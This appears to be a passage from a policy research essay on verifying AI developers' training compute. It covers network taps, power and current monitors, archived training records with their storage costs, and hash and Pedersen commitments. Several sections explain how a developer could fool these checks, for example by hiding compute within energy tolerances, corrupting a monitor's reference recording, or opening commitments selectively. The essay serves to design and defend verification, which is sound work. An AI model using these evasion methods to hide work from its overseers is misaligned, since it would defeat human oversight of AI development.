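Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. A developer that cannot produce traffic matching the hashes fails outright. If the traffic matches but a rerun gives a different result, the manifest may be false or the equipment faulty, and the two sides have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, the two sides also investigate, and no verdict is released from the room.

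As with committed training data, the verifier can choose its search method later, so a developer that wants to hide something has to guess what future software will detect. By the sampling formula, if 3,000 random checks find no false items, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the record is false, provided each check would expose a false item.

Unlike a log, the taps also make it harder to use the results of hidden work. The weights of a model trained secretly inside a sealed group of servers would have to leave through a monitored cable, where they would appear in the traffic. Someone could try another route, such as radio signals or the power line, but Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below the kilobit-per-second range. At one kilobit per second, the 810 GB of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 205 years to transmit, while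 a page of text describing a secret experiment's result would take less than half a minute. The taps would therefore be more effective against secret models than against the algorithmic research that worries Lifland.

Training is harder to monitor than serving customers. When a model answers requests, a sealed group can be as small as a few hundred chips. During training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so either the whole cluster has to be one sealed group or the taps have to handle much faster internal links, probably by sampling them. Cankaya aims to use existing components and keep the cost of the equipment below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Some parts of the system do not exist yet, such as a filter for hidden signals built as a fixed circuit without software. The system would also need guards, inspections of the cabling, and control over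 who enters the building and what they carry.

### Electricity as a cross-check

Power meters are simpler than network taps and would not require the developer to give anyone access to its data. Every operation uses energy, so a developer with a large hidden run should draw more power than its declared work would require. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss if it measured only total energy.

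Estimating computation from energy use could miss a great deal, because the energy per operation varies. On Nvidia A100 chips, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros takes little energy. A developer can run its declared work on numbers that take less energy to multiply, then use the energy saved for undeclared work.

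A chip that uses 42% of its 16-bit capacity for declared work performs 131 trillion declared operations a second. This work draws between 144 and 287 watts, depending on the energy per operation. The power that the chip draws apart from calculation can vary by another 41 watts. The verifier has to accept any total within these ranges, which leaves the developer up to 143 + 41 = 184 watts for hidden work. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts can power 361 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. They fit in the remaining 58% of the time because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

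In general, the hidden work as a share of capacity can be at most

β = min[ (h · (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔP/F) / r_cov, γ · (1 − h) ]

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_hi and r_lo are its highest and lowest energy per operation, and r_cov is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the range of the remaining power, F is the chip's capacity per second, and γ is the relative speed of the hidden format. The limit is highest when h is 42%. If the hidden work also has to be 16-bit, which is likelier for training a leading model, the highest value falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

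These are worst cases, and a real developer may be unable to reach every extreme at once, so Kimpson and colleagues tried an actual attack. They matched the energy use of an honest run while secretly performing work worth up to 41% of the chip's capacity. They could lower the theoretical limit to 5.9%, but only if the verifier reruns the declared work and knows the original chips' clock speed, the chips are warm, and the hidden work resembles one of two samples of AI computation they measured. Nobody can yet monitor the clock speed reliably from outside, and without that information the limit stays near 100% even if the verifier reruns everything. The measurements cover one type of GPU, and the paper does not extend the formula to a whole data center.

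A developer could also hide work by exploiting differences between machines. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers, A and B. Server A's readings fit either 100 units of training or 200 of text generation, and server B's fit either 200 of training or 100 of text generation. The developer declares 100 units of training on A and 100 of text generation on B, but actually did 200 of text generation on A and 200 of training on B, so half of its work is hidden. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier reject declarations that assign work to machines this inefficiently.

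Rapid changes in a chip's current are more informative than its total energy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (idling and running finished models). The resulting monitor raises an alarm whenever the current matches neither, so it needs no examples of cheating.

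The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. In one test, the GPU alternated between declared work and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is excellent for a single chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate a rate. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for hundreds of chips triggering alarms at the same time, since a large run needs many chips at once.

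The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. A corrupt reference is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarms on declared work. The verifier could guard against this by running a known training job from time to time and checking that the alarm goes off. Both sides should also keep the raw reference recording and commit to it, so that a later verifier can search it for signs of training.

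A recording of a chip's current can contradict a log entry that the chip was idle, which a replay cannot do. The method is less useful for chips that are allowed to train, because Kimpson's monitor does not distinguish a declared training run from an undeclared one. Such a sensor also may not be able to replace a power meter. The probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a related study of 17 models on one H200 GPU, does not respond to steady current, so it cannot measure total energy.

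### What each side concedes

Dean and Larsen accept that a company's executives could lie in their disclosures, and that employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Their proposal, which they published quickly and without much confidence in any particular detail, relies on auditors with access to the company and on a legal system that punishes false reports. That is a reasonable basis within one country but a poor one between rival states, because the government that should punish the company may have ordered the deception.

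Cankaya accepts that a failed check does not show whether the developer cheated or a stray particle flipped a bit. How the two sides should settle such a case remains open, and Cankaya calls the paper's account of possible attacks underdeveloped. Even with the taps, somebody still has to compare the work in the captured traffic with the capacity of the chips, and Cankaya leaves that accounting to a later draft.

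Each approach also depends on the other. The verifier needs the manifest, which is itself a log written by the developer, to make sense of the captured traffic, and needs outside evidence to check whether the log is true. But a developer can start hash-chaining its log this week, while taps and sensors require an agreement, new equipment and access to the building. A log committed now would at least give later investigators a fixed account to compare with whatever outside records survive, such as electricity bills.

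### Data centers that the verifier does not know about

Both approaches fail if the developer has chips that the verifier doesn't know about. A developer with 20,000 chips in an unlisted building can keep a perfect log for all its other chips and pass every check on their traffic. The log will look complete because it is checked against an incomplete list of chips. A registry that tracks chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed, would help with new chips, but less with those already sold.

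The remaining evidence has to come from intelligence agencies, satellite images and people. Baker and colleagues note that a secret data center needs builders, maintenance staff, and suppliers of chips and electricity, any of whom might report it. They suggest that the developer regularly send employees to an office that the verifier controls. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the developer cannot tell who reported something. Baker and colleagues doubt that this would always work against a state that kept its staff loyal and told each person very little.

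A hash could help with completeness in these interviews. Baker and colleagues describe a closely supervised computer on which an employee reads the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their own work. The verifier does not see the text, but takes its hash and compares it with the declaration the developer made elsewhere. The employee can then say whether a project or building is missing. If the developer committed to the declaration in 2026, an interviewer could still show the original in 2036 to a retired engineer, who may by then have less to fear from answering.

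## What to keep, how finely, and what it costs

A published commitment is 32 bytes, whether it covers one page or an entire training run. The record behind it can range from a few gigabytes to several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), depending on how much of the run the developer saves. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published many details of the run and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues based their estimates on it.

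### The size of one training run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Each step used 4 million tokens for the first 252 million tokens, then 8 million until the total reached 2.87 trillion, and 16 million after that. This makes about 1.15 million steps, which fits the 1.2 million that Meta planned for. A round million is close enough for estimating storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate their audit with a run of only 100,000 steps, and using that number here would greatly understate the storage for anything saved at every step.

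The 810 GB of weights are in the 16-bit format that the chips mostly calculate with, which takes two bytes per weight. The full training state is about seven times as large. Training programs commonly keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit format so that small changes are not lost to rounding, and Meta's optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. These three numbers take four bytes each, which together with the 16-bit copy makes 14 bytes per weight, or 5.7 TB in total. The developer could save a seventh of the space by leaving out the 16-bit copy, which is a rounded version of the 32-bit one.

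The training data are small by comparison. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 15.6 trillion tokens take up 62 TB, about as much as the text they represent. A compute log is smaller still. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for this run, so a log with one 200-byte entry per GPU-hour would be about 6 GB.

| What the developer keeps | Size |
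|---|---|
| The published commitment | 32 bytes |
| A compute log with one entry per GPU-hour | 6 GB |
| Six hashes for each layer at every step | 24 GB |
| The training data, as tokens | 62 TB |
| The weights from the latest 100 steps | 81 TB |
| The full training state at 1,000 points | 5.7 PB |
| The weights after every step | 810 PB |
| The full training state after every step | 5.7 EB |

Keeping the weights from every step would take more than three times the capacity of the 240 PB storage system that Meta used for the training. Write speed would be less of a problem, because the system could sustain 2 TB a second. Each copy would take 0.4 seconds to write, and an average step took about six seconds.

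Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose a rolling window, in which the developer keeps the weights from the latest 100 steps and overwrites older ones, at an estimated cost of about $50,000 a year. At six seconds a step, the window covers only ten minutes, so a verifier would have to choose a step and send its challenge almost immediately. The window is useful for inspections during a run, but it wouldn't help with an inspection in 2036. For that, as they acknowledge, the developer needs either the weights from every step or saved states from which it can replay the run exactly.

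### How far apart to save the states

If a developer saves N evenly spaced states of size s, the trade-off is simple:

storage = N × s

cost of replaying one interval = 1/N of the run

Storing 1,000 states takes 5.7 PB, and replaying one interval takes 3.8 × 10^22 operations, about an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The replay would occupy 1,024 H100s for about 30 hours and cost about $62,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. Storing 100 states takes only 0.57 PB, but each replay costs $620,000.

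Saving a state every 1,000 steps would not disrupt training much, because developers already have to save often to limit the work they lose to interruptions. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. The extra expense comes from keeping the files. Some developers already keep widely spaced checkpoints for other purposes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes averaging four checkpoints of a 375-billion-parameter model, taken 1,500 steps apart, to get the starting point for the next stage of training.

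Hashing the full training state at every step adds only 32 MB of data over the run and makes widely spaced saved states much more useful. If the developer's training is exactly repeatable, a verifier who wants to check step 417,300 can start from the state saved at step 417,000, replay 301 steps and compare each result with its hash. Reaching a randomly chosen step requires replaying, on average, half the interval between saved states. The developer can also recreate any deleted state on request.

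Replaying one training step costs about $60 and requires seeing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole step would keep them hidden, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours and cost about $14,000. To lower the cost per check, they propose a mixture of about 10,600 checks, nearly all of them on single operations, for a total of $326,000. If rivals can agree on a trusted cluster, they can check far more of the run for the same money.

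### Ten years in an archive

Cloud companies sell cheap storage for files that customers rarely open. *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists AWS's cheapest archive at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or about $1 per terabyte. At that price, keeping a terabyte for ten years costs about $120. Retrieving a file takes 12 to 48 hours, but that delay hardly matters for records that have been stored for a decade.

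The 1,000 states and the training data would therefore cost about $690,000 to store. AWS already spreads each file across separate sites, but they are all in one region and under one company's control. Three independent copies would cost about $2.1 million, adding 2 to 3% to the $60 million to $120 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for the run itself. Storing a single copy of the weights from every step would cost $97 million, about as much as training the model.

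The cloud price includes replacing worn-out disks or tapes. A state that will not leave its best model with a foreign company, even encrypted, would have to buy its own equipment and periodically copy everything to new media. AWS says its archive is significantly cheaper than maintaining tape on a customer's own premises. AWS is selling the archive, but its comparison suggests that a government vault may cost more than the cloud price. If the vault cost twice as much, the three copies would come to about $4 million, still a small part of the cost of the run.

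These prices also show how many states are worth keeping. If storing one state costs a, rerunning the whole training costs C, and the developer expects R replays, then

total cost = N × a + R × C/N,

which is lowest when

N = √(R × C/a).

For Llama, storing three copies of one state for ten years costs about $2,000, and a full rerun costs $62 million. At those prices, keeping 1,000 states is cheapest for about 33 replays. The cheapest number is about 300 states for three replays and about 3,200 for 330. A developer that overestimates the number of replays by a factor of ten therefore keeps only about three times the cheapest number of states.

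The developer can also reduce the number of stored states later, because deleting a state does not affect its hash. It could keep 1,000 states for the first few years and then thin them to 100. If computing became ten times cheaper in the meantime, replaying one of the longer intervals would cost the same as replaying a short one today.

That calculation assumes suitable chips still exist. If a verifier in 2036 has to emulate the old chips using 1,000 times as much computation, replaying one interval of 1,000 steps would take as many operations as the entire original run. Checking a single step would still be practical, but only if the developer had kept the state from just before it.

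Random selection during the run could provide such states. The developer would hold the full state from each of the latest 100 steps and send the verifier its newest hash every few minutes. A public random number would then select each step with a probability of one in 1,000, and the developer would archive the states from just before the selected steps. The developer could not safely cheat late in the run, because every step would have the same chance of selection. By the end, it would have archived about 1,000 states, which again take up 5.7 PB. A verifier could then check all the selected steps with the same amount of computation as replaying one ordinary interval.

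The same states would still work as starting points for longer replays, although the longest gap between them would be about seven times the average. Nobody has tested this arrangement. Writing 5.7 TB every six seconds would use about half the sustained throughput of Meta's storage system.

Liu and Sharma avoid most of this storage by replaying selected steps during the run. Their certificate takes little space, but a verifier who later stops trusting the recording program has no saved states to replay.

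### A model with 1.6 trillion weights

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the best-documented models of 2026 with more than a trillion weights. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least about 350,000 steps.

DeepSeek's main optimizer, Muon, keeps one running average per weight, while Meta's keeps two. If this average and the main copy of the weights are stored as 32-bit numbers, and the working copy as 16-bit numbers, the training state takes ten bytes per weight, or 16 TB in total. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, which puts DeepSeek's run at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of Llama's total.

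| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Training data, as tokens | 62 TB | 132 TB |
| One full training state | 5.7 TB | 16 TB |
| 1,000 states | 5.7 PB | 16 PB |
| Weights after every step | 810 PB | 1.1 EB |

Storage costs more relative to training for a mixture-of-experts model, because the developer has to save all the weights even though each token passes through only about 3% of them. Keeping three copies of 1,000 states for ten years would cost about $5.8 million. If DeepSeek paid the same price per operation as Meta, that would be roughly 20 to 40% of the cost of the run.

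Keeping fewer states would solve this. By the same formula, 300 states are enough for 33 replays. The archive would then cost about $1.8 million, and replaying one interval would take 3.2 × 10^22 operations, slightly fewer than for Llama. Requiring every developer to save a state every 1,000 steps would burden some much more than others. Limiting the number of operations between states would be fairer.

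### Runs, transcripts and traffic that the example leaves out

A finished model is the result of many experiments. Before training Llama, Meta trained small models to predict how a large one would perform, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each. Even the largest of these runs took only about a quarter as much computing as one interval of the main run. A verifier could feasibly repeat such a run from the beginning, so the developer needs to keep only the code, settings, seeds, data order and a hash of the result. The developer should keep saved states from a large run even if it is abandoned, because the weights may be useful and a compute cap would probably count the run.

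Large runs can also return to an earlier saved state and continue from there. DeepSeek describes a system that does this automatically when the training error jumps, then routes tokens differently for a while. After its interruptions, Meta would also have had to repeat any steps taken since the last saved state. The record has to include the discarded steps, or the compute log will contain chip-hours that no recorded step accounts for. It also has to include any averaging of checkpoints. Meta produced its final pretrained model by averaging checkpoints from the end of the run, so a verifier who replayed only the last interval would get different weights.

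For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek already keeps much of the necessary record for engineering reasons. Its system saves each token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would make short answers more likely to survive, which would train the model to be brief. DeepSeek also logs every command the model runs in its test environments, along with the result, and can replay a session from this log. DeepSeek would still need to hash these files and stop deleting them.

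The text of a trillion generated tokens takes up only 4 TB. Other intermediate results are much larger. DeepSeek trained the final model to imitate more than ten specialized "teacher" models, and temporarily saved 7,168 numbers from a teacher for each token. At two bytes per number, a trillion tokens would produce 14 PB. Keeping the teachers' weights and recalculating these numbers would take far less storage, 32 TB for ten teachers as large as the final model. Each teacher also needs its own training record, because otherwise forbidden data could enter the final model through a teacher.

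Customer traffic can take up more storage than anything else. A service that handled 10 trillion tokens a day would produce 14.6 PB a year, more than twice the size of the 1,000 Llama states. Many customers would also object to the developer keeping their text permanently. A developer could instead hash everything, keep the full text for a month, and then archive 1% of it, selected with a public random number. The sample would show roughly how the service used its chips, but it would probably miss a single conversation in which someone used the model to design a weapon.

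### Retention periods in existing law

Existing AI laws mainly require developers to keep documents about their systems, not the files needed to replay training. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and its automatic logs for at least six months. Most general-purpose model providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep the model's documentation for ten years. This documentation describes the training data and the amount of computing used, but does not include the data or the checkpoints. California's SB 53 requires developers that remove sensitive passages from their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years.

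A treaty would need a different starting date as well as a longer list of files. The ten years under European law begin when a provider puts a system or model on the market, but a developer could use a powerful model internally for years without selling it. Counting from the end of training would cover such models too. At current archive prices, keeping the Llama record for each additional decade would cost about $2 million.

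### Three levels of record

The costs below are for Llama 3.1 405B, with three copies kept for ten years at the cloud price.

| Level of record | Storage | Cost | What a verifier could establish later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and the compute log | 30 GB | About $10 | Whether files that survive elsewhere, such as a released model or a public dataset, match the commitment, and how many chip-hours the developer logged |
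| Also 1,000 full states, the data and the code | 5.7 PB | About $2 million | Also whether the recorded data and code produced the weights, what texts the data contained, and how capable the model was at 1,000 points in training |
| Also the weights after every step, all experiments and all reinforcement-learning transcripts | Over 810 PB | Over $290 million | Also how capable the model was after any step, when it acquired a particular behavior, and which methods the developer tried and rejected |

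Even the most expensive level does not include the optimizer's values at every step. Adding them would raise the cost to about $2 billion. A verifier could then check any step directly, but exact replay from the middle level also lets a verifier check any step, using a thousandth of the storage.

At the lowest level, computing the hashes costs far more than storing them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the six hashes per layer could add as much as $1.5 million to the cost of a $100 million run. A developer that hashed only its data and 1,000 saved states would avoid nearly all of this expense, but could then change its account of what happened between the saved states.

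The middle level is the best value for a large run. Hashes alone are a reasonable minimum for everything else, as long as the developer also keeps the code and seeds of its small experiments. A developer that is undecided should save the states for now, because it can delete them at any time but can recreate them only while exact replay still works.

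## Keeping a commitment sound until it is opened

An archive that lasts for decades is of little use if the 32-byte commitment to it fails first. Binding has to hold until the commitment is opened. After that, the verifier has seen the record, so the developer gains nothing by finding another one that fits. Hiding has to hold for as long as the unopened parts are worth keeping secret, which may be much longer. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

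Binding and hiding cannot both be absolute, so a designer must choose which one depends on a computation being difficult. Binding cannot be absolute for a large record, because giving every possible record a different commitment requires at least as many commitments as records. A commitment to 5.7 petabytes would then have to be about 5.7 petabytes long. The practical choice is between salted hashes and schemes with perfect hiding, the best known being Torben Pedersen's from 1991.

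### Pedersen commitments

A Pedersen commitment to a number m is

c = g^m · h^r

where r is a secret random number. The public values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which powers repeat after q steps, for a prime number q. As a toy example, keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and let g = 2, h = 8 and q = 11. A developer that commits to 5 with r = 4 publishes 2^5 · 8^4, which leaves a remainder of 18.

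Every possible m fits this commitment with exactly one r. The value 18 therefore reveals nothing about m, however much computing power the verifier has. But a developer that knows the relation between the two public values, here 8 = 2^3, can open the commitment as any number it likes. To claim that m was 1, it reveals r = 9, because 2^1 · 8^9 also leaves 18. In general, if h = g^x, the new random number is

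r′ = r + (m − m′)/x (mod q).

Finding x is called the discrete logarithm problem. It has long seemed infeasible for ordinary computers in groups of realistic size, but a large quantum computer could solve it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. One solution would break every commitment that used the same g and h, including those made decades earlier. Both sides must also be sure that whoever chose g and h did not learn x.

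Pedersen commitments are attractive because multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the two numbers. A developer could therefore commit to the chip-hours of each job and prove the total without opening any job's commitment, though it would also have to prove that no entry was negative. For a record that may stay sealed for decades, a Pedersen commitment is useful only alongside a salted hash of the same record. The developer is then bound as long as either scheme holds. A leak from either one would reveal the record, but a hash with a 512-bit salt leaks practically nothing.

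### How MD5 and SHA-1 fell

Two widely used hash functions have also failed. Ronald Rivest published MD5, which has 128-bit outputs, in 1992. Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component in 1996. In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented collisions in the complete function, each of which took a large IBM computer about an hour to find. By 2006, an ordinary laptop could find one in less than a minute.

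SHA-1, a US standard from 1995 with 160-bit outputs, lasted longer. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues described an attack that needed about 2^69 steps instead of the expected 2^80. Researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced the first actual collision in February 2017, using the equivalent of 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one GPU. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin rented GPUs for about $75,000 and produced a collision between two files that began with different text of their choosing.

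A dishonest developer would want a collision of this last kind. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger demonstrated the danger in 2007 by publishing an MD5 hash as proof that they knew who would win the next US presidential election. They had prepared 12 PDF files with that hash, each naming a different winner.

The trick worked only because they built all 12 files before publishing the hash. If they had prepared only one file, replacing it later would have required a second preimage, which is far harder to find than a collision. A 2009 preimage attack on MD5 takes about 2^123 steps, hardly better than the 2^128 needed for guessing. If someone learns to find SHA-256 collisions in 2035, developers will have to stop using it for new commitments, but they still won't be able to rewrite a record they committed to in 2026.

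The margin is smaller for very long files. For a one-terabyte file, a general method that John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier described in 2005 finds a second preimage for MD5 in roughly 2^94 steps. A machine computing 10^21 hashes a second would need about eight months. For SHA-256, the same method takes about 2^222 steps.

A state might also have a secret collision attack when it commits. Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, carried a Microsoft signature that its makers had forged using an unpublished method for finding MD5 collisions.

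### What a quantum computer could do to SHA-256

Quantum computers would speed up attacks on hash functions, but by much less than attacks on Pedersen commitments.

| Attack | Steps on an ordinary computer | Steps on a quantum computer | Deadline for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a SHA-256 collision | 2^128 | 2^85 with an enormous quantum memory, or about 2^102 with a small one | Before committing |
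| Finding a second preimage for a short SHA-256 record | 2^256 | 2^128 | Before the opening |
| Reopening a Pedersen commitment on a 256-bit elliptic curve | 2^128 with the best method known publicly before December 2026 | Few enough to be practical on a large machine | Before the opening |

The figure of 2^85 comes from an algorithm that Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp described in 1997. The algorithm also needs about 2^85 memory entries that a quantum computer can read in superposition, and nobody knows how to build such a memory. A method from 2017 doesn't need this memory but takes more steps. With either method, a quantum computer built in 2040 would come too late to find a collision for a commitment made in 2026.

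The second-preimage attack uses Lov Grover's search algorithm from 1996. Its steps must run one after another, and K machines together are only √K times as fast as one. At a microsecond per step, a single machine would need about 10^25 years, and a billion machines would need about 3 × 10^20 years.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

A new mathematical attack is a more serious danger than faster searching, and AI models now find such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Like AES, SHA-256 scrambles data in repeated steps, so it is a natural target for the same kind of research. Human researchers had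 already found a practical collision in 2024 for a version with 31 steps instead of 64.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

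Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in those standards and urged organizations to move to them faster. NIST did not name any weakened algorithm either. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer to research Anthropic had already published on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards, and not to the unpublished discoveries.

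Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from the NSA's December 2 advice. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA steered operators away from these curves but still allowed larger ones and RSA, an older method. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and RSA (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026). According to Soghoian, Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, is broken. Without waiting for confirmation, Google has announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

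None of them reports a weakness in a hash function, and there is some indirect evidence against one. NIST's post-quantum standards include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, with SHA-256 as one option. If the discoveries really leave all the standards unaffected, they probably don't include a practical way to find second preimages for SHA-256. They could still include a way to find collisions, because SLH-DSA's security does not depend on collision resistance. ML-DSA, another of the standards, does depend on it, but uses SHAKE256, from the newer SHA-3 family. The public evidence is therefore more reassuring about old SHA-256 commitments than about new ones, and slightly favors adding SHA-3 to new ones.

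NIST does not plan to replace its main hash functions because of quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes a move to new schemes for signatures and key establishment.

If attackers can forge signatures on 256-bit elliptic curves by 2036, a signature from 2026 may no longer prove which root the developer committed to. The developer could dismiss its own signature as a forgery, and a verifier could forge the developer's signature on a false root. The two sides can avoid this dispute if each keeps a copy of the root from the start and deposits another with independent witnesses.

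Several other parts of a record system may depend on elliptic curves:

- *Document addresses.* In the tree of Meiklejohn and colleagues, a rival that calculated the secret key could work out the address of a suspected document and compare it with the addresses visible in earlier proofs.
- *Zero-knowledge proofs.* Some use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list of methods to look for. A developer might be able to forge new proofs of this kind, but one that the verifier checked before anyone could forge them would still be good evidence.
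- *Copies sent to an archive.* If a developer encrypted the connection with keys agreed over an elliptic curve, a rival that recorded the traffic might later read the whole record, even though the hash still hides it.

### Two hash functions and a later renewal

CIRG, a group of cryptographers, reviewed Anthropic's lattice results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group encouraged combining encryption and signature schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace each scheme quickly. Both recommendations also suit hashes.

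The escrow that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea already combines two hash functions. A developer can do this by publishing two hashes of the same salted record:

c = (H_a(r || m), H_b(r || m))

The two hash functions should have unrelated designs, so that one discovery is unlikely to break both. The NSA designed SHA-256, while a European team designed SHA-3 on a different principle. China's standard, SM3, is similar in structure to SHA-256, so an agreement between China and the United States might do better to combine SM3 with SHA-3.

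Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that a pair of hashes from different functions may be only slightly harder to break than the stronger one alone. The second hash is therefore useful mainly as protection in case one function is broken. Both functions must process the record itself. Hashing the SHA-256 output with SHA-3 would not help, because two records with the same SHA-256 hash would also have the same final hash.

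Using two functions from the start protects against a sudden failure, while renewal deals with a gradual one. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta had already proposed in 1992 that people renew a time-stamp before its hash function fails. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007 also known as RFC 4998, sets out two ways to do this for archived documents. If only the signature on a time-stamp is becoming weak, the archive obtains a new time-stamp that covers the old one, without touching the documents. If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive must read every document d again and compute

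h′ = H_new(H_new(d) || H_new(E))

where E is all the earlier evidence. It then puts these values in a new tree and obtains a time-stamp for the root.

For a sealed training record, the developer can do the same without showing the verifier anything. Suppose it published c1 = H1(r1 || m) in 2026 and renews in 2031 with a new function and a new salt:

c2 = H2(r2 || r1 || c1 || m)

The verifier cannot see whether the developer put the same record into c2, but a false renewal would not help the developer. If c2 contained a different record m′, the developer could open both commitments only if m′ also matched c1, which it could not arrange in 2031, while H1 was still secure. The old salt has to be part of c2, because otherwise the developer could put m′ into c2, wait until H1 failed, and then search for a salt that made m′ match c1.

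After H1 fails, it is too late to renew, because the developer could first find a false record that matches c1 and then renew that one.

Users of MD5 had eight years of warning between the first collision in its central component and the first collision in the full function, and users of SHA-1 had 12 years. AI may shorten this warning time, and those who discover a weakness may not tell everyone at once. Anthropic and OpenAI informed the US government before the public, so one side of a treaty could learn of a weakness before the other.

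Renewing the hashes of the 1,000 saved states of a Llama-sized run means reading 5.7 petabytes. At the hashing speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, this would take one large server 53 days, or 53 servers one day. To renew the hash of a training state that it did not save, the developer must first recreate the state by exact replay. Otherwise it can only hash the old hash, which leaves that entry no stronger than the old hash function.

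### Lost files, lost salts and selective opening

Even if the hash function remains secure, the developer may be unable or unwilling to open the record. Merkle trees limit the harm from accidental damage. If a developer has only one hash for a 5.7-terabyte state and a disk error flips one bit, the whole file fails the check. With a tree over one-megabyte blocks, only the damaged block fails, and both sides can identify it.

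Salts are easier to lose than files because they look like meaningless data. Ten billion documents with 32-byte salts need 320 gigabytes of them. The developer can instead derive each salt from a single secret key with a keyed hash:

r_i = F(k, i)

A developer that derives every salt from a single key, k, has only 32 bytes to protect. It could split k among five officials or outside institutions so that any three can restore it. Revealing one document's salt does not expose the others, but a leak of k exposes them all. This method also conflicts with deletion under privacy law, because the developer cannot destroy one document's salt while it still has k.

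A developer that has kept everything may still try to open only the favorable parts. Suppose 1% of the items in a record are false and the verifier selects 100 at random. The sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one false item. But if the agreement lets the developer excuse up to two of the 100 as lost, it can claim to have lost the false ones, and the chance of catching it falls to about 8%. The 63% figure therefore holds only if the verifier counts every missing item as false.

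A developer could also set up selective opening before sealing the record, by publishing commitments to several versions of its history and later opening whichever is convenient. Stevens and his colleagues did something similar with their predictions, but they needed a collision and the developer would not. To prevent this, the developer should submit one numbered commitment per reporting period, and the agreement should recognize no others.

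### Testing the archive during the waiting years

The verifier can check during the wait that the files still exist, but it can't simply ask for random pieces of a secret record.

One solution is for the developer to encrypt the archive, build a second Merkle tree over the encrypted blocks and publish its root. The verifier then names random blocks, and the developer returns them with their inclusion proofs. The verifier cannot read the blocks without the key. The developer could pass this test with an archive of encrypted junk, so the two sides should first compare a sample of the archive with the real record inside a trusted cluster.

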